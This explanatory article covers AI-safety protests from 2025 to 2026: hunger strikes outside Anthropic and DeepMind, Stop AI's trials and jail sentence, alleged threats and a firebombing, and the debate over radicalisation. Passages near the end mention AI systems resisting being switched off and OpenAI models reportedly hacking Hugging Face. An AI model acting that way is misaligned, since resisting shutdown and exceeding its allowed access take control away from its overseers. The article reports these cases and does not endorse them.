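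A few days into the fast, Trazzi wrote that he had joined partly to support Reichstadter, and that he would not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example. He had also told an acquaintance beforehand that other people might follow if he did it. One person, Denys Sheremet, did. He flew in from Amsterdam to fast beside Trazzi and said he would stay for one to three weeks.

### What the strikers asked for

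Reichstadter, who was 45, ate chicken and pasta on the evening of 31 August, then took only water, electrolytes and vitamins. He started his protest the next day. By Sunday 7 September, he had gone a week without food, according to Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025).

On the first day, Reichstadter left a letter with the security guard in Anthropic's lobby, asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing AI and do everything he could to stop the AI race. The San Francisco Standard lists three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. However, Reichstadter said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, so Amodei could have ended the fast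 by agreeing to a meeting, without halting any AI development.

Trazzi asked for less. His opening statement, which Remmelt (2025) reprinted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, called on the company's staff to do everything in their power to stop the race, but his concrete request was conditional. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models (the most advanced ones) if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi thought that if enough chief executives said this in public, they could coordinate a pause.

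In Trazzi's interviews with Business Insider, the promise became one not to *release* any more frontier models. A company could keep that promise and still train models and use them for its own research. Unlike a halt to development, a halt to releases would therefore do little to address Trazzi's greatest fear, which was AI that automates AI research.

### Why fast instead of blocking a door

Refusing food is not a crime, and neither man blocked an entrance. This helped Reichstadter in practice, because he was due in court over his blockades at OpenAI and a judge had barred him from its premises. Trazzi sat outside the building where PauseAI had protested in June, and doing so did not break PauseAI's rule on obeying the law.

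A blockade burdens a company, its staff, the police and the courts, as well as the protesters who go to jail, whereas a hunger striker bears nearly all of the burden personally. Chaining the doors of an open office can hold up work even if nobody inside cares about the protest, but a fast can succeed only if it troubles the people inside or makes outsiders think badly of them.

Reichstadter was counting on the consciences of people at Anthropic. On a video call he told Sheremet the story of Abraham, who persuades God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there, and added, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." Amodei had signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so he could hardly dismiss the fear as absurd. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, Reichstadter said he could not live with himself unless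 he did everything in his power to make sure there was a world for his children. He also cited the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, after which national opinion shifted towards civil rights, though thousands of children marched and went to jail there and he was protesting alone in San Francisco.

Reichstadter fasted for 30 days and Sheremet for 16. Trazzi fasted for about a week, from 5 to 11 September, and stopped on the advice of two doctors after he fainted. Amodei did not meet Reichstadter, Hassabis did not make the promise, and both companies continued developing frontier models.

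### The argument over hunger strikes

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared the strikers' fears. Mikhail Samin, who also campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, wrote during the first days that he admired their courage but wished they had not started. He thought a hunger strike could work if it had a just demand, a body of supporters, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He did not think a few outsiders could make an AI company concede, or that the sight of someone starving would explain to a passer-by why AI might kill everyone. He thought it could easily make that view seem more eccentric.

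Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter. Trazzi said he himself had not called Hassabis a villain and was asking for something consistent with what Hassabis had already said about safety. Samin answered that a hunger strike makes its target look like a villain whatever the striker says, because the target appears to be choosing to let someone suffer. Another participant asked whether any protest avoids implying that its target is doing wrong. Perhaps none does, but a fast makes the accusation unusually personal, and Trazzi was directing his at Hassabis, whose cooperation he wanted.

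They also disagreed about the promise itself. Samin thought it useless in practice because the other companies would never all agree unless the American government made them. He suggested asking Hassabis to call on governments to stop everyone. One reader, though sceptical of the fasts, thought the demand was clever because its condition would probably never be met. DeepMind could therefore accept it while giving up almost nothing, and the campaign for a pause would gain a valuable statement from a leading company.

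The acquaintance who had spoken to Trazzi before he began also argued that DeepMind could ignore him if he was not prepared to die, and that if he did die, the movement would lose someone useful and DeepMind should still ignore him. This is a strong objection to a fast meant as a threat, but Trazzi wanted publicity and company more than to threaten DeepMind. Around the fourth day, he could point to two articles in Business Insider and three more interviews with journalists. The Telegraph, The Verge and Sky News later covered the protest too. Samin had expected little coverage in the United States and said he would partly change his mind if a good message went viral there. The strikers got attention, but nobody measured whether readers became more worried about AI or simply thought the strikers odd.

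One commenter on a forum for effective altruists was harsher, and thought Reichstadter's fast was closer to deluded self-harm than to legitimate protest. The commenter thought it had no chance of coercing Anthropic and little chance of reaching anyone who did not already agree, and worried that praise from the community would encourage imitators. Another participant objected that people there dismissed such tactics too quickly, but admitted that the evidence that large nonviolent protests work might not apply to hunger strikes. The worry about imitation was reasonable, since Trazzi hoped others would join him. He had arranged for medics nearby and described the fast as relatively safe. He stopped when doctors told him to, but only after he had fainted.

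Trazzi had offered to resume his argument with Samin at the end of the year. He followed up with a 22-minute film, which he announced on 8 January in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), where he said that the protest had received internal support from DeepMind employees. During the fast he had already described encouragement from people on the street, including Google and DeepMind staff. Samin replied at the time that some DeepMind employees had long been very worried about extinction, so their sympathy did not mean they would act differently. Trazzi's claim of internal support may well be true, but it doesn't show that the employees who sympathized would change what they do.

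Later that month Hassabis came close to giving Trazzi what he had asked for. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join in. "I think so," he said. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that he also said a pause would need international collaboration. His answer was weaker than a promise that DeepMind would stop.

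In a report to the film's donors, *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi called this the film's main impact. The film had 87,000 views, and friends at DeepMind had sent him comments about it. He assumed that staff there had watched it and that this had put pressure on Hassabis or prompted the question. The timing fits, but he offers no other evidence. Hassabis gave a different account in the same answer, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes at greater length. He said he was already on record about what he wanted, and that it had always been his "dream" that the companies would collaborate as AGI approached.

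By July 2026, Hassabis wanted an American standards body to see new models 30 days before launch, and the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerged, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. These proposals are closer to the request Samin had recommended than to the one Trazzi made.

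## Courts, a threat of violence and wider protest, October 2025 to December 2026

When Reichstadter ended his fast outside Anthropic, he, Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn still faced trial over the blockades at OpenAI. Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, which summarises reporting by the news site SFGATE, describes Stop AI's plan to turn the case into a referendum on AI. The group wanted a jury to hear why its members had blocked the doors, and it wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify.

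### The subpoena and the postponed trial

On 3 November 2025 a man tried to hand Altman a subpoena, an order to give evidence in court, while Altman was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at a San Francisco theatre. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* identifies the man as an investigator from the city's Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. The office said it had already tried to serve the subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. Altman did not take the papers. The host, Manny Yekutiel, took them and passed them to a security official, according to Occupy SF's *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*.

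The video spread quickly and brought Stop AI more attention than most of its blockades had. The group wrote that ordinary jurors would be asked about the threat of extinction for "the first time in human history", and accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". But a judge quashed the subpoena in December, so Altman did not have to testify.

Kirchner missed a court hearing on 21 November and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. The trial was due to start on a Friday in early December. The day before, police arrested Reichstadter at another protest outside OpenAI's headquarters and jailed him for allegedly breaking the judge's order to stay away. The court then postponed the trial.

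In 2026, Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. It is unclear what happened to the charges against Reichstadter for the blockades or for allegedly breaching the order.

### What the necessity defence required

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Under California's standard jury instructions, this defence requires that the defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one avoided, and did not substantially contribute to the emergency. She must also have believed, as a reasonable person in her position would have, that the act was necessary. The defendant has to show that all of this is more likely than not, and the judge puts the defence to the jury only if enough evidence supports it.

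Some of these conditions favoured Kaufmyn. Her sincerity is hard to doubt, and the danger from a chained door is small compared with human extinction. Altman's evidence might have helped her show that a reasonable person would have shared her belief. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that she cited his statement that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". She hoped to issue the subpoena again if the judge allowed the defence.

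The emergency and the lack of a legal alternative were much harder to show. A prosecutor could point out, without taking a view on whether AI might kill everyone, that OpenAI's offices were closed on the day of the blockade and that the police had offered to let the protesters carry on from the pavement. The prosecutor could also point to PauseAI's nearly two years of lawful protest against the same company.

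Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence, and less if not. The San Francisco District Attorney's announcement of her conviction does not mention necessity, and it is unclear whether the judge let the jury consider it.

### The verdict and the jail sentence

In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on four counts under California's Penal Code: interfering with OpenAI's business (section 602.1(a)), trespassing with intent to do so (section 602(k)), unlawful assembly (section 407) and refusing to disperse (section 409). The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

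Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and guessed that she would get about 30 days, but the judge gave her 14. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she would serve seven, because each day counted as two. She could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. She was also ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which Mishaan said they would challenge. In 2024 a Stop AI organiser had hoped that a successful necessity defence would leave members legally free to keep blocking the company, but Kaufmyn was convicted.

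She surrendered on 14 August. Her sentence drew a larger audience than her trial had. About 20 Stop AI members had attended a press conference on the steps of City Hall on the morning she was due in court, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn said she had been given only a few days' notice of the date. From jail, she spoke to the national news programme Democracy Now! in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights research group and said supporters were calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk".

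Democracy Now! introduced Kaufmyn as believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had already been in the county jail in December, so it is more accurate to call Kaufmyn the first person known to serve a sentence for it. She told the programme that AI systems might eventually take control and kill everyone, but she spent more of her short statement on surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the war in Gaza. The jury trial was supposed to make people think about extinction. It is hard to tell whether sympathetic listeners were worried about extinction or about the harms she said AI was already doing.

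### Kirchner's disappearance

In the weeks after the subpoena, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, whom KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) describes as Stop AI's interim leader. Goldman writes that it happened during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Callers then told the police that he was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco and "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Particle.news dates the lockdown to 21 November, the day Kirchner missed his hearing.

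No court has tested these allegations, because Kirchner disappeared. Hall, whom Kirchner had allegedly attacked, told SFGATE that he had been on a gruelling search for him. Nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened the following year. On the livestream of her press conference, Kaufmyn asked him to get in touch, saying that they could all "learn from our past mistakes".

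In April 2026 Stop AI announced that it had removed both founders during 2025. Later reports still link Reichstadter to the group. When he spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, Gazetteer SF called him arguably the best-known activist "currently affiliated" with Stop AI. In November Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, called him its co-founder, which would be true even if he had left. KALW listed the 30-day hunger strike among Stop AI's own actions. He may have kept protesting alongside members who no longer counted him as one of them, a difference that reporters and passers-by would probably not have noticed.

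### The firebombing and the argument about radicalisation

On 10 April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. He also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his public defender calls the case "a property crime at best", since nobody was hurt, and that his lawyers say he was in an acute mental health crisis.

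Moreno-Gama belonged to neither PauseAI nor Stop AI, but he had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said the answer was a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

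Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic* and has followed both groups for years, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive smarter-than-human AI. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but thought she was raising the stakes. She saw the lockdown of OpenAI's offices as a warning that people had ignored.

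Elmore replied that PauseAI explicitly prohibits violence, vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages. She said the Discord server was global, open to the public and separate from the channels where PauseAI US organises. Moreno-Gama had never got any further towards an official role. Elmore was on her way to Washington to prepare for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and said she felt smeared. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, argued that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because such organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

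Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, also warned against lumping such groups together. He compared the protesters to the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who broke machines. In his account, the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about how machinery was being introduced. He thought dismissing today's critics could similarly breed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

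Kirchner is better evidence for Weiss-Blatt's argument than Moreno-Gama is. Moreno-Gama was a stranger who posted 34 messages in two years and may have formed his views anywhere, whereas Kirchner helped found a group that promised never to turn violent and, if the reports are right, gave up on that promise. Sizemore's argument does not fit Kirchner's case well, since Kirchner had plenty of nonviolent work to do. Still, two cases are too few to tell how often such talk leads to violence, and many people have heard the same warnings from the AI companies. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. If the idea itself is dangerous to anxious people, toning down the protesters' warnings would remove only one source of it.

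Weiss-Blatt's criticism applies more strongly to some of Stop AI's language than to Elmore's placard. A warning that a technology may kill everyone doesn't imply any particular response, but accusing a specific company of attempted murder invites people to think of self-defence. Reichstadter had also told the crowd at the chained doors that they had a "right of necessity" to act. Stop AI used that argument only to justify nonviolent lawbreaking, but someone who is sure that the threat is real and imminent might think it justifies violence too.

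### Larger protests

People kept protesting after both episodes. About 300 marched in London in February 2026, compared with perhaps 75 at the DeepMind protest the previous June. In March, nearly 200 gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, then marched on OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. They wanted Amodei to commit publicly to pausing AI development. Futurism names Michaël Trazzi as an organiser, for a group called Stop the AI Race. Trazzi called the March protest the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

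The March crowd included former technology workers, researchers and members of PauseAI. Reichstadter took part, and Sizemore said that Stop AI did too. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since the split, but some people from each side attended the same protest. That probably increased turnout, but it also made the groups harder to tell apart.

Other people also began occupying buildings, often for different reasons. Khan describes how more than 30 student activists occupied a building in Washington that housed an OpenAI lobbying office. They objected to AI's effects on jobs and water, and to the industry's political influence. Police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Reichstadter began another fast in September, this time at City Hall.

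On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) reports seeing at least four people, including Reichstadter, in handcuffs for blocking the front doors to the lobby. A police lieutenant said they would be released with a ticket and a court date. Most of the crowd had left before the arrests.

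Many of the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic itself had told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* reports that Jacob Coxon attended, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of gambling with people's lives. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke at the protest, as he had at Kaufmyn's press conference, where he urged people to take direct, nonviolent action. Stop AI's early critics had said that it lacked expert support, so it helped the group to have an AI professor argue for direct action, though one professor's support does not show a scientific consensus.

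Police also arrested at least four people that day at the Nasdaq building in New York, where protesters rushed to block the door. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes that protest mainly to fears that pension funds would lose money if the AI boom collapsed, and to anger about Anthropic's work for the military. Counting the two crowds together would therefore overstate how many people were protesting over the risk of human extinction.

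These protests were several times larger than Stop AI's in early 2025, when about 35 people came to the February blockade. But fewer people protested at Anthropic in November than in March, despite the stock market launch and the publicity around Coxon's resignation. Stop AI's own events stayed small, with about 20 people at Kaufmyn's press conference and about 20 when she spoke after her sentencing. The larger crowds came when several groups with different aims protested together, and most of those people did not risk arrest.

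### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Four days after the arrests, on 23 November, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He had protested against Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. His main demand was an end to recursive self-improvement, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with him at a table laid with empty plates.

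Callender published eight conditions and said that meeting any one of them would end the fast, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*. Anthropic could halt all AI research and training and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Governments could ratify a treaty that stopped AI development, or California or the federal government could use executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within its jurisdiction. The least demanding condition was a warning on every Anthropic product, headed "AI might kill everyone". The warning would explain why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources or resist being switched off, and describe an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

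His other conditions did not depend on Anthropic or on any new law. He would stop if his health fell below limits he had set, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if he found a better use for his time. These conditions let him stop without conceding defeat. Reichstadter had ended his hunger strike without getting the meeting he demanded, when by his own account his body was beginning to shut down.

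Like Trazzi's request in 2025, the warning label is something a company could agree to without giving up any research. Anthropic had already given investors much the same warning in a prospectus, but a label on every product would reach every customer. Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI next. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) found a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. The protest outside Anthropic fit that description. More than 100 people came, about four blocked the doors and one began an open-ended fast. The rest may still have been sincere. A person can believe that extinction is likely and still think that getting arrested or starving would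 do nothing to prevent it, as Mikhail Samin had argued about the fasts of 2025.

On 30 November, the eighth day of Callender's fast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). He said no safety or security incident had prompted it.

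The timing is weak evidence that the protests contributed to the delay. Earlier in November Anthropic had disclosed that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. Many prominent accelerationists, who favour faster AI progress, had joined other figures in the AI world in a statement calling the company disingenuous about AI safety, and one of its researchers had resigned publicly. Any of these is at least as likely an explanation as the protests, and several may have played a part. The delay also fell far short of what the protesters had asked for. Callender was still outside the building on 2 December, his tenth day without food.
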